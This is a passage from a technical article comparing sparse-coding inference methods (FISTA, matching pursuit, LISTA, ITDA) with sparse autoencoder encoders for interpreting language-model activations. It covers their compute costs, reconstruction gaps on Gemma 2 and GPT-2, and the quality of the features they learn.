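FISTA, the fast version of ISTA, adds momentum. Before step 2, it moves the code further in the direction of its last change, then computes the residual from that point. The momentum starts at zero and grows over the iterations. After t iterations, the upper bound on the excess loss is proportional to 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA. Reducing the bound a hundredfold therefore takes about 10 times as many iterations with FISTA and 100 times as many with ISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that both methods can correct an early mistake in the support, since a coefficient that falls to zero can later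 become nonzero again.

FISTA converges to the lowest possible loss wherever it starts. In the example that is still 0.8 for each feature, not 1. At the minimum, each active atom must have a dot product of exactly λ with the residual, so some of the activation always remains unexplained. For two active atoms with overlap ρ, each coefficient is too small by

λ / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is −½, so the loss is 0.2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the factor of ½ on the reconstruction error, which halves the shrinkage for a given λ. Comparing values of λ between papers therefore requires checking each paper's objective.

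A simple remedy is to keep the support that FISTA finds and refit the coefficients by least squares. This gives (0, 1, 1) in the example, but refitting cannot help when the support is wrong.

The locally competitive algorithm, which Christopher Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, finds the same minimum in a different way. Each latent has an internal state u and an output s = max(u − λ, 0).

1. Set every state to zero, and compute each latent's drive, the dot product of its atom with y.
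2. From each drive, subtract the output of every other latent multiplied by the overlap between the two atoms.
3. Move each state a small fraction of the way towards the result.
4. Recompute the outputs, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the states settle.

In step 2, called explaining away, an active latent lowers the evidence for every latent whose atom overlaps positively with its own. In the example the overlaps are negative, so latents 2 and 3 raise the evidence for each other instead. Each has a drive of 0.5 and settles at a state of 0.9, which gives an output of 0.8. Latent 1 settles at −0.2 and stays off.

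The threshold can instead pass u through unchanged whenever u exceeds λ, as a JumpReLU does. This removes the shrinkage, and the example settles at (0, 1, 1). However, the corresponding objective is no longer convex, so the method can settle on a code that is not the best one.

Vafaii and colleagues use similar dynamics in BeFOND, a sparse-coding model without an encoder. Each latent is either on or off, and its state is the log-odds that it is on. The activation drives the states, overlapping latents compete, and each state is pulled towards a value that reflects how often its feature normally occurs.

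### How positive overlaps mislead greedy methods

In the 120-degree example, matching pursuit's first coefficients were too small, and later steps could add to them. When atoms overlap positively, the first coefficient is too large instead. Suppose two atoms overlap by 0.6 and both features are present at strength 1. The first atom chosen gets 1.6, because its score includes part of the other feature, and the second gets only 0.64. Non-negative matching pursuit cannot correct this, because the first atom's score is negative after the second step and the method never lowers a coefficient. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use this kind of inflation as an argument for FISTA, which adjusts both coefficients together.

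A greedy method can also choose an atom that should not be there at all. Consider these atoms in three dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)

If features 1 and 2 are present at strength 1, the true code and y are both (1, 1, 0), and the atoms score 1, 1 and 1.2. Atom 3 scores highest because it overlaps with both active atoms, so all three greedy methods choose it first even though feature 3 is absent.

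| Method | Code |
|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, three steps | (0.28, 0.28, 1.2) |
| Gradient pursuit, three steps | (0.28, 0.60, 0.84) |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | (0.44, 0, 0.94) |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, three steps | (1, 1, 0) |
| FISTA with λ = 0.1, at convergence | (0.86, 0.86, 0.07) |

Matching pursuit cannot change its code any further, because no atom has a positive score on what remains of the input. Gradient pursuit has begun to lower the false coefficient and would lower it further with more steps. Orthogonal matching pursuit removes the false coefficient completely, but only after choosing one more atom than there are features, so it would return a wrong code if k were set to the true number of features. FISTA finds both features but leaves a small false coefficient proportional to λ.

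Sometimes no solver finds the true code. In the first toy case, where a false code has a smaller ℓ1 penalty than the true one, FISTA and orthogonal matching pursuit both use the third feature, which is absent.

As a general rule, *Beyond Nyquist* (2009) says that greedy methods work well when codes are extremely sparse and that ℓ1 methods are usually more powerful otherwise. It adds that greedy methods are attractive for large problems because they need little computation.

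### Between encoder and solver

The line between an encoder and a solver is less sharp than it seems. Starting from zero, one iteration of non-negative ISTA computes

s = ReLU(ηDᵀy − ηλ)

which is a standard SAE encoder whose rows are scaled copies of the atoms and whose offsets are all −ηλ. An SAE learns these weights freely, and it stops after one iteration.

Learned ISTA (LISTA) keeps several iterations and learns the weights of each. Its update is

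s ← S(As + By)

where S is the shrinking and thresholding step. In ordinary ISTA, the matrices A and B follow from the dictionary and the step size. In LISTA they are free parameters, as are the thresholds, and training can set them differently for each layer. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) interprets the SAE architecture in these terms, as a shallow LISTA network for non-negative codes.

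According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA needs 10 to 20 layers to match the solution quality that FISTA reaches in more than 100 iterations. The impossibility proof for one-layer encoders does not apply to LISTA, but LISTA is still amortised because it learns its shortcuts from a training set. FISTA's convergence guarantee does not extend to LISTA on unfamiliar activations.

FISTA can also start from the encoder's code. With enough iterations the starting point makes no difference, because the objective is convex. Barin-Pacela and colleagues confirmed this, finding identical MCC after 100 iterations whether FISTA started from zero or from the encoder's code. After 1 to 10 iterations, starting from the encoder's code gave a modest advantage for TopK SAEs and a negligible one for the other types. Outside SAEs, *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized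 Inference* (2026) uses a LISTA-style network to produce the starting point for a solver in a model with several layers of codes.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use matching pursuit as the encoder. Their MP-SAE subtracts the decoder's offset from the activation, then runs a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps. It scores atoms with the dictionary, so it has no separate encoder weights. Because training backpropagates through all the steps, the dictionary adapts to matching pursuit.

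The MP-SAE adds up the amounts from all its steps, so it can return to an atom and increase its coefficient. Costa and colleagues state that the residual shrinks towards the part of the activation that no combination of atoms can express. But their selection rule takes the largest signed score, and under that rule the claim fails for some dictionaries. In the three-dimensional example above, the method gets stuck even though the atoms can express any activation. This is less likely with a large dictionary, which will usually contain an atom with a positive score.

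*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adds that users can change the number of steps after training, and that extra steps never increase the reconstruction error. Matching pursuit guarantees only that the residual is perpendicular to the last atom chosen. But the paper finds that in trained MP-SAEs the residual is often nearly perpendicular to all the atoms chosen so far, as orthogonal matching pursuit would ensure.

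Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) goes furthest from the SAE, because it doesn't train the dictionary by gradient descent either. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build the dictionary from stored activations:

1. Start with a few common activations as atoms.
2. Code each new activation with the current dictionary.
3. If the squared reconstruction error exceeds a chosen threshold, scale the activation to length one and add it as an atom.
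4. Remove duplicates.

The text of the ITDA paper gives matching pursuit as the solver, but its listing of the training procedure calls orthogonal matching pursuit. Building the dictionary takes about 1 per cent of the time needed to train an SAE, and each atom is a stored activation labelled with the prompt and token that produced it. But if activations are sums of features, each stored activation is itself a mixture, so an ITDA code describes which stored examples an activation resembles rather than which features it contains.

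### Counting the arithmetic

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran 200 FISTA iterations per activation on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. The model's activations have 2,304 entries, so one pass through an encoder takes

16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 38 million multiply-adds

Each FISTA iteration needs two products of this size, one to compute the reconstruction and one to compare the residual with every atom, so 200 iterations take about 15 billion multiply-adds. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, including the token embedding table, which it reuses to compute its output. A forward pass takes roughly one multiply-add per parameter for each token. Finding a token's code at a single layer therefore takes nearly six times as much computation as running the whole model on that token.

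Matching pursuit compares the residual with every atom once per step, and updating the residual takes almost no compute. Fifty steps take 1.9 billion multiply-adds, an eighth of FISTA's total and somewhat less than a forward pass.

| Method | Multiply-adds per activation | Multiple of encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 38 million | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, 50 steps | 1.9 billion | 50 |
| Matching pursuit, 50 steps, stored overlaps | 39 million | 1.02 |
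| Gemma 2 2B forward pass | 2.6 billion | 69 |
| LISTA, 10 layers | 3.1 billion | 81 |
| Gradient pursuit, 50 steps, dense products | 5.7 billion | 150 |
| FISTA, 200 iterations | 15 billion | 400 |
| FISTA, 200 iterations, stored overlaps | 54 billion | 1,420 |

The rows with stored overlaps apply when the overlap between every pair of atoms has been computed in advance and stored in a table. Matching pursuit then needs to compare all the atoms with y only once. After each step, it updates all the scores by subtracting a multiple of one column of the overlap table, which takes 16,384 multiply-adds. Barin-Pacela and colleagues implicitly assume such a table when they say that the computation for a matching-pursuit step is proportional to the number of latents.

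The table has 268 million entries and takes up about half a gigabyte at 16 bits per entry. Its size grows with the square of the number of latents, so it would take up 550 gigabytes for the largest dictionary that Vafaii and colleagues train, which has about 524,000 latents.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also suggest storing the overlaps for FISTA. At this size, that increases the arithmetic, because multiplying by the full table takes 268 million multiply-adds per iteration instead of 75 million. Storing the overlaps reduces the arithmetic only if there are fewer than twice as many latents as dimensions, or if the program skips the zeros in the code. Skipping the zeros in a code with 100 non-zero coefficients would reduce an iteration to 1.6 million multiply-adds.

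LISTA has the same problem, because each layer has a square matrix with 268 million learned weights. Ten layers with separate weights would contain more parameters than Gemma 2 2B.

### What parallel hardware changes

The number of multiply-adds is a poor guide to running time on a GPU, which is fast when it can perform the same large matrix product for thousands of activations at once. An encoder needs only one such product. FISTA needs a sequence of them, and although each iteration must run after the previous one, every iteration can use the whole GPU. A GPU that sustained 50 trillion multiply-adds per second could run 200 iterations of FISTA on about 3,300 activations per second, or on a billion activations in three and a half days.

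Greedy methods fit this hardware less well. Each activation soon has its own set of chosen atoms, so the program must gather different dictionary columns for each one and solve many small least-squares problems. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* timed this on an Nvidia A10G GPU, for an ordinary SAE with 4,096 latents, 512 dimensions and 64 active latents. The encoder processed 2.25 million tokens per second and orthogonal matching pursuit processed 207, making pursuit almost 11,000 times slower. Pursuit's 64 rounds of comparing atoms with the residual would make it only about 64 times slower. Most of the slowdown must therefore come from the sequential steps, the memory access and the refits, and better code could remove some of it.

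Choosing several atoms per step also helps. The same paper tested this on a dictionary whose atoms have only seven non-zero entries each, with custom GPU code:

| Atoms chosen per step | Tokens per second | Relative reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,305 | 0.458 |
| 4 | 53,924 | 0.465 |
| 16 | 214,774 | 0.489 |
| 64 | 689,364 | 0.546 |

Choosing four atoms at a time makes the solver four times faster and barely affects the error. Choosing all 64 at once prevents explaining away during selection, and the solver then differs from a TopK encoder mainly in refitting the coefficients. The solver is unusually fast here because the atoms are sparse, so it would be slower with ordinary dictionaries.

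The extra computing time matters much less for offline analysis than for monitoring a model while it runs. Even at 207 tokens per second, coding 10,000 tokens takes less than a minute, though a billion would take eight weeks. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* therefore recommends the encoder for online use and orthogonal matching pursuit for offline analysis of its most compressed dictionaries.

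## How large is the gap on familiar data?

When the test data resemble the training data, better inference improves the codes noticeably but the reconstructions only slightly. On synthetic data, O'Neill and colleagues raised the mean correlation coefficient by about 0.1 when they replaced a linear encoder with a multilayer one. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) replaced the encoders of trained language-model SAEs with gradient pursuit, which reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent.

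### Training an encoder on the true codes

O'Neill and colleagues built their synthetic activations from a random dictionary of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions. Each activation had exactly three active features, with strengths drawn from a standard normal distribution. They ran the experiment with the true codes known, with the true dictionary known, and with neither known.

When the true codes are known, the encoder can be trained without a dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues trained it to maximise the cosine similarity between its output and the true code. They compared the usual linear encoder, which has 128 weights here, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which add a hidden layer. The widest MLP had 1,024 hidden units and reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the linear encoder's. The linear encoder's score had already levelled off, so extra training would not have helped it. Adding offsets to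 it made no statistically significant difference.

The difference was slightly larger in a bigger version of the test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 activations. MLPs with between 256 and 1,024 hidden units all overtook the linear encoder after about 3 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations, or about three seconds on a GPU sustaining 50 trillion multiply-adds per second. The narrowest MLP has 307,200 weights and the linear encoder has 200,000, so the MLP takes only about 50% more compute to run. Adding a hidden layer therefore takes far less compute than using a solver, but the MLP is still an amortised encoder and might fail on unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

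The absolute scores are hard to interpret because half the true strengths are negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot output negative numbers. In the small setting, an encoder that returned every positive strength exactly, and zero everywhere else, would have an MCC of only about 0.73. The MLPs have the same restriction, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

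### Fixing the true dictionary

In the known-dictionary setting, O'Neill and colleagues fixed the decoder to the true atoms and trained only the encoder to minimise reconstruction error. The dictionary has no error, so the wrong codes must come from inference or from the objective.

The MLPs' MCC was nearly 10 per cent higher than the linear encoder's, and an MLP with 32 hidden units did about as well as one with 256. Inference-time optimisation (ITO), which started from the linear encoder's codes and improved each one by gradient descent, did better still.

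The comparison between the linear encoder and the MLPs is clean because both use the same dictionary and the same objective. The comparison with ITO is less clean because the objective O'Neill and colleagues give for the encoders contains only the reconstruction error, while ITO's also includes an ℓ1 penalty. Because the dictionary has twice as many atoms as dimensions, many codes reconstruct an activation well, and training an encoder on reconstruction alone does little to favour the sparse ones. Some of ITO's advantage may therefore come from the penalty rather than from optimising each code separately. However, O'Neill and colleagues say a stronger solver, such as matching pursuit, might have improved ITO's score.

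### Learning both

SAEs normally have to learn the codes and the dictionary together. O'Neill and colleagues tested this setting with 1,024 activations for training and another 1,024 for testing. The linear encoder, the MLPs and ITO reached a similar MCC, with the MLPs slightly ahead. Sparse coding, which inferred the codes for each input separately while learning its own dictionary, scored more than 10 per cent higher.

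ITO was the best method with the true dictionary, but it gained almost nothing with the SAE's dictionary. This suggests that the SAE's dictionary was now the main limitation. The atom scores support this, since the dictionaries from sparse coding and the MLPs scored about 10 per cent better than the SAE's. However, the training set had only 1,024 activations, and an SAE might learn a better dictionary with more data.

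Sparse coding also beat the SAE in nearly every other combination of total features, dimensions and active features that O'Neill and colleagues tried. Its advantage was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. These results probably understate what sparse coding can do, because the implementation was basic. Least-angle regression, an established algorithm for ℓ1 problems, recovered both codes and atoms significantly better.

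Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a much larger difference on synthetic data with 50 to 200 latents and 3 to 10 active features. The SAEs' MCC levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even where per-input methods recovered the codes almost perfectly. However, this comparison did not isolate the encoder, and replacing it with FISTA on the SAE's dictionary did not close the gap.

### Common and rare features

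In the experiments above, every feature was equally likely to be active. Features in language models vary widely in frequency, so O'Neill and colleagues repeated their tests with a Zipf distribution, in which the weight of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i. With 16 features, the most common one has 16 times the weight of the rarest. A feature's weight affected both how often it was active and how strong it was.

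| Setting | MCC, equal frequencies | MCC, Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Known codes, MLPs | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Known dictionary, highest score | about 0.75 | about 0.85 |
| Neither known, all methods | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because each setting has a different training objective. Within each row, the uneven frequencies make inference easier when the codes or dictionary are known, but make learning both from scratch harder. A likely reason is that a few common features dominate most activations, leaving fewer combinations to separate, while rare features appear too seldom for the methods to learn their atoms.

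The methods' ranking stayed broadly the same. MLPs still beat the linear encoder when the codes were known, and wider MLPs gained more than before. Sparse coding still did best when neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, but by a smaller margin. So on more realistic data, the advantage of per-input inference can shrink even as total error grows.

### The first swaps on language models

Nobody knows the true codes for a language model, so experimenters measure reconstruction instead. A common measure is loss recovered. The experimenter replaces the model's activations with reconstructions, lets the model finish its computation, and records how much worse it predicts the next token:

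loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstructions − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

"Loss with zeros" means the loss when the experimenter replaces the activations with zeros. If the normal loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 10 and the loss with reconstructions is 3.14, the SAE has recovered 98 per cent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the first frozen-dictionary swaps of this kind in early 2024, using gradient pursuit and a one-layer language model. The SAEs were mostly the older ReLU type with an ℓ1 penalty. At the same L0 (number of active latents), gradient pursuit recovered more of the loss than the encoders did. A random dictionary of the same size performed very poorly, which shows that a strong solver cannot make up for a bad dictionary.

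At low L0, part of this improvement came from a better dictionary rather than better inference. A solver can use one dictionary at any L0, but each encoder works at roughly the L0 it learned in training. The team therefore compared one dictionary at many values of L0 with a series of separately trained SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that with a target of 10 active latents, the dictionary of an SAE trained to activate about 100 worked better than the dictionary of one trained to activate 10. The comparison measures the encoder alone only when the dictionary is the same and the solver uses the SAE's own L0.

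Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that the gap between encoder and solver was much smaller for Gated SAEs than for ordinary ReLU SAEs, partly because Gated SAEs avoid the shrinkage that the ℓ1 penalty causes. To test whether shrinkage explained the whole difference, the researchers kept the directions of an ordinary SAE's encoder and decoder fixed and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This corrected the shrinkage but accounted for only part of the difference.

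If the gap is small for Gated SAEs, it may also be small for the newer JumpReLU SAEs, because a Gated encoder with shared weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. However, the two types use different training objectives.

The Google DeepMind team also compared the codes produced by the encoder and by gradient pursuit for an SAE with about 40 active latents. For one interpretable latent, the strengths under the two methods agreed closely where the latent was strongly active but were almost uncorrelated where it was weak. Gradient pursuit often chose different latents from the encoder. It also reconstructed activations better than a method that kept the encoder's top latents and optimised only their strengths, so it must have selected latents that were more useful for reconstruction. The team inspected a few examples and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but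 did not compare it systematically.

### Splitting the error on Gemma 2 9B

Engels and colleagues tested larger SAEs trained on a much larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They used JumpReLU SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection at layer 20, choosing those with about 60 active latents and dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. The test text came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and other text, which is the ordinary kind of input such SAEs are meant to handle.

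Their measure was the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always returns the average activation. Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to the FVU of SAEs with W latents:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

The curve gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but if the curve continues, even an infinitely large one would leave 18.6 per cent of the variance unexplained.

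To find out what this error consists of, Engels and colleagues split it into two parts:

1. Compute the SAE's error, y − ŷ, for a large set of activations.
2. Fit a linear map B that predicts the error from the activation y.
3. Call By the linear error.
4. Call the remainder, y − ŷ − By, the nonlinear error.

An SAE should miss the directions that represent features its dictionary lacks, and a linear map can partly recover what is missing. Engels and colleagues therefore expected that features the SAE had not yet learned would appear mainly in the linear error. The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 of the total variance regardless of dictionary size, so most of the improvement from larger dictionaries came from reducing the linear error.

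Engels and colleagues tested whether a weak encoder could explain the nonlinear error. They kept each dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, using the same number of latents for each activation as the SAE. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error barely changed.

The paper does not specify whether "3 to 5 per cent" is relative or in percentage points. Elsewhere it uses "an absolute 5 percent" for percentage points, so the figure is probably relative. For the smallest dictionary, the FVU would then fall from 0.31 to about 0.30. If the figure is in percentage points, the FVU would fall to between 0.26 and 0.28. In both cases, most of the error remains after the swap.

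However, encoder error can also be linear. In a one-pass encoder, each active latent's score, including any cross-talk, is a linear function of the activation, so the resulting error is linear too as long as the set of active latents stays the same. Engels and colleagues count only the reduction in nonlinear error as "encoder error", which leaves out any encoder error that their linear map can predict. The fall in total FVU is therefore the better estimate of the gap.

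Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit may mainly correct easy linear errors such as shrinkage, and note that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. The difference in length is weak evidence of shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter on average even when it is unbiased. An unbiased reconstruction that misses 20 per cent of the squared length will be about 11 per cent shorter.

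Gradient pursuit is not an exact solver, so a better one might reduce the FVU further. But some of the nonlinear error may remain with any solver, because activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable latents. The nonlinear error also affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

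### Measurements from 2026

More recent tests also find modest gains in reconstruction. In one, the comparison from *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* described earlier, the solver's latents overlapped with the encoder's by about 82 per cent, so if 64 latents are active, the solver replaces about 12 of them.

Those SAEs were unusual in ways that could affect the gap. Their encoder weights were copies of the sparsely connected decoder weights, so training could not turn the encoder's rows away from the decoder's atoms to reduce cross-talk. In the main experiments, they also trained on only 200,000 tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope.

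Vafaii and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Sun and colleagues added ISTA steps to BatchTopK SAEs at inference. The extra steps improved reconstruction but made little difference to how well a simple classifier could detect concepts from the codes.

### Why reconstruction changes so little

A linear encoder must make some errors, but they can be small on typical inputs. The rank argument gives a lower bound on the cross-talk between latents. If the disturbances from different features are independent, the cross-talk on a typical score is at least

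√[(k − 1)(N − M) / (M(N − 1))]

for N features in M dimensions, with k active at strength 1. This gives the following values:

| Setting | N | M | k | Minimum cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, small | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0.37 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B, smallest dictionary | 16,384 | 3,584 | 60 | 0.11 |

The minimum is much lower for Gemma than for the synthetic data. Gemma's minimum would rise only to 0.13 if the model had infinitely many features, with 60 active at once. These numbers show that the synthetic problems are harder for a linear encoder than their small size suggests. They do not predict the size of the gap, because real features do not occur independently and a trained encoder may be well above the minimum.

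Dictionary error also makes the encoder's contribution look smaller. If the dictionary alone leaves 25 per cent of the variance unexplained and the encoder adds 1 percentage point, perfect inference can reduce the total error by only about 4 per cent. The synthetic tests avoid this problem because they use a known dictionary, which adds no error of its own.

An SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together. Training can favour atoms that a linear encoder detects easily, since atoms it often misses do little to reduce the loss. A solver using the same dictionary may therefore improve little on the encoder.

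### How the support can change anyway

Some mistakes in the code barely change the reconstruction error. Changing the code from s to s′ changes the reconstruction by D(s′ − s), which is small when the change only swaps one atom for another that is nearly parallel to it. Large dictionaries may contain many such pairs, because they often split one broad feature into several similar ones.

For example, suppose 50 features are active at strength 1 and their atoms are perpendicular. Each atom has a near-duplicate that overlaps with it by 0.95, and the encoder chooses the near-duplicate for ten of the features. The best strength for each wrong atom is 0.95, which leaves an error of

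1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

The ten mistakes together leave a reconstruction error of 0.975, only about 2 per cent of the total squared length of 50, even though a fifth of the support is wrong.

If the dictionary also misses a quarter of the variance, the total FVU is about 0.265 with the encoder's mistakes and 0.25 without them. A solver that corrected all ten mistakes would then reduce the FVU by 5.5 per cent, slightly more than gradient pursuit achieved on Gemma Scope. So the small gain that Engels and colleagues measured is compatible with an encoder that gets many latents wrong, but is not evidence of one.

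Weak latents have a similar effect. L0 counts every active latent equally, but a latent at strength 0.1 contributes a hundredth as much squared length as one at strength 1. If a code has 50 latents at strength 1 and ten at strength 0.1, replacing all ten weak ones changes a sixth of the support but affects only about 0.2 per cent of the squared length. This fits the Google DeepMind team's finding that the encoder and gradient pursuit agreed on strong activations but not on weak ones.

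MCC and reconstruction error are sensitive to different mistakes. Halving every strength in a perfect code leaves 25 per cent of the squared length unexplained but does not change the MCC, because correlation ignores scale. Swapping near-duplicate atoms can lower the MCC sharply while barely affecting reconstruction. The two measures also differed, though less sharply, when O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with SAEs at matched L0. Sparse coding had only slightly lower reconstruction error but a clearer advantage in MCC. The exact comparison depends on the cut-off below which a value counts as zero, because their sparse-coding method produced many tiny values instead of exact zeros.

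When a solver changes the support, the new latents may not be more accurate, as the earlier toy case with y = (1, 1) showed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data with known features, gives an example in which better reconstruction is misleading. Its experiments varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions forcing the features to overlap more. As the overlap increased, SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder explained more of the variance, while the other SAEs explained less. *SynthSAEBench* attributes the increase to matching pursuit overfitting the interference between features.

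## Does training with better inference give better features?

Better inference during training does not reliably give better features. SAEs trained with matching pursuit reconstruct activations better than ordinary SAEs, but they often do worse at detecting concepts. The best results so far come from BeFOND, the sparse-coding model without an encoder. But BeFOND also learns its dictionary in a new way, and that seems to matter at least as much as its inference.

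An encoder's mistakes can end up in the dictionary because training adjusts the atoms to fit the codes. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ and never occur together. The encoder correctly codes f₁ as (1, 0), but it codes f₂ as (0.2, 1) because of cross-talk. The dictionary that reconstructs both inputs perfectly from these codes is

d₁ = f₁, d₂ = f₂ − 0.2f₁

The second atom points 11 degrees away from its feature, which cancels the cross-talk. Reconstruction is perfect, so the only pressure to correct the error is a slightly higher sparsity penalty. Replacing the encoder with better inference while keeping the dictionary frozen would not reveal the error, because (0.2, 1) is now the only code that reproduces f₂ exactly. Only training with better inference from the start could show how much encoders misalign atoms in this way.

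### The argument for a weak encoder

Some researchers prefer a simple encoder because a stronger one might find features that the model itself cannot detect. Bricken and colleagues raised this concern in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early paper on SAEs for language models. Each neuron in a model's next layer receives the activation through one linear projection, much as an SAE latent does. If detecting a feature takes 200 solver iterations, the model may never detect it, and the feature would then not help explain how the model works.

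O'Neill and colleagues consider this restriction too strict, since many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation produce the activations. But the argument for the restriction is about how the model reads an activation, not how it produces one. Reading can also take several steps, because a feed-forward block has a hidden layer and more blocks follow it, so the model can compute things that no single projection can. An encoder with one hidden layer has roughly the same form as one such block, so the argument is weaker against multilayer encoders than against long-running solvers.

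The decoder offers some protection too. However complex the encoder, each latent contributes one fixed direction to the reconstruction, and training doesn't reward a latent that doesn't help to reconstruct the activation. But a latent can help with reconstruction and be easy to interpret without the model using it. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the latent's value and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

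### Three encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues compared three ways of inferring codes on GPT-2 Small: a linear encoder with a ReLU, an MLP with 8,448 hidden units, and the locally competitive algorithm with 100 steps of inference per batch. They trained on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each method learned a dictionary of 16,896 atoms.

To score interpretability, they drew 500 latents at random from each method and followed this procedure:

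1. Collect the ten tokens that activate the latent most strongly, and the output tokens that its atom promotes or suppresses most.
2. Ask GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to explain the latent from this evidence.
3. Give the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4o, along with at least five new examples that activate the latent and five that do not.
4. Ask the second copy which examples activate the latent, and compute its F1 score.

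F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true positives found).

| Method | Normalised reconstruction error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoder | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

Dead latents are latents that never activate. The figure of 19 for sparse coding includes only values above 0.00001, because none of its codes contained exact zeros.

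The MLP encoder scored higher on interpretability while also using fewer active latents and reconstructing more accurately. This is evidence against the view that a stronger encoder must produce unnatural features. It does not support per-input inference, because the MLP is also a one-pass encoder, and sparse coding, which does infer codes separately for each input, scored no higher than the linear SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's weak result to an implementation they had not optimised for this scale, and say the MLP's advantage still needs an explanation.

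The scores are hard to interpret. With five positive and five negative examples, a judge that always answers "active" gets an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the median for the linear SAE. When an explanation scores lower, either the explanation or the judging is poor, and the linear SAE may have been a weak baseline. The explanations also came only from the strongest activations, where latents tend to look cleanest.

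O'Neill and colleagues also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856 for their significance test, but with one score for each of 1,500 latents the maximum is 1,499. Either the test used more observations than there were latents, or the figure is wrong. The difference between the medians, 0.6 and 0.83, is still large, but it comes from one layer of one small model, and the linear SAE was the older ReLU type with an ℓ1 penalty.

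### Matching pursuit and hierarchies

*From Flat to Hierarchical* makes a more specific case for better inference. Many concepts form hierarchies, such as "animal", "dog" and "poodle". The paper builds on earlier evidence that language models store parent and child concepts in perpendicular directions, while the directions for siblings such as "poodle" and "terrier" may overlap. It tests whether SAEs can learn a dictionary with this structure.

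The test data contained 20 features in two levels. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. The SAEs failed in different ways when siblings overlapped only a little:

- ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs tilted the child atoms towards their parents, although they preserved the overlap between siblings.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, kept parents and children apart but gave siblings a negative overlap that the true atoms did not have.
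- MP-SAEs, which use a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps as their encoder, recovered both relationships.

The MP-SAE's advantage held for low to moderate overlap between siblings. With high overlap it also began to fail, and it eventually kept the levels separate by giving up structure within them.

These data suit matching pursuit particularly well. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so removing a parent leaves a perpendicular child unchanged. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges this and presents the MP-SAE as a tool for studying one kind of structure, rather than as a better SAE in general. It also notes that the method may work less well on flat or heavily entangled features.

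The paper also trained MP-SAEs on four vision models, where they explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. The atoms in their dictionaries overlapped more overall than those of standard SAEs, but the atoms that matching pursuit chose together for one input overlapped less. A one-pass encoder might struggle with such a dictionary, since it has no way to avoid choosing several overlapping atoms at once. Better inference can therefore make a wider range of dictionaries usable.

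On CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, standard SAEs mostly learned latents that responded either to images or to text, while many of the MP-SAE's latents responded to both. The paper measured this with a modality score, the latent's average activation on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and on text. A score near 0.5 means that these two averages are similar, but not necessarily that the latent represents a concept common to both. A latent that responded to dogs in images and to money in captions could get the same score.

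### Better reconstruction with worse features

*SynthSAEBench* tested MP-SAEs on a larger problem with known answers. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are common and others rare, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

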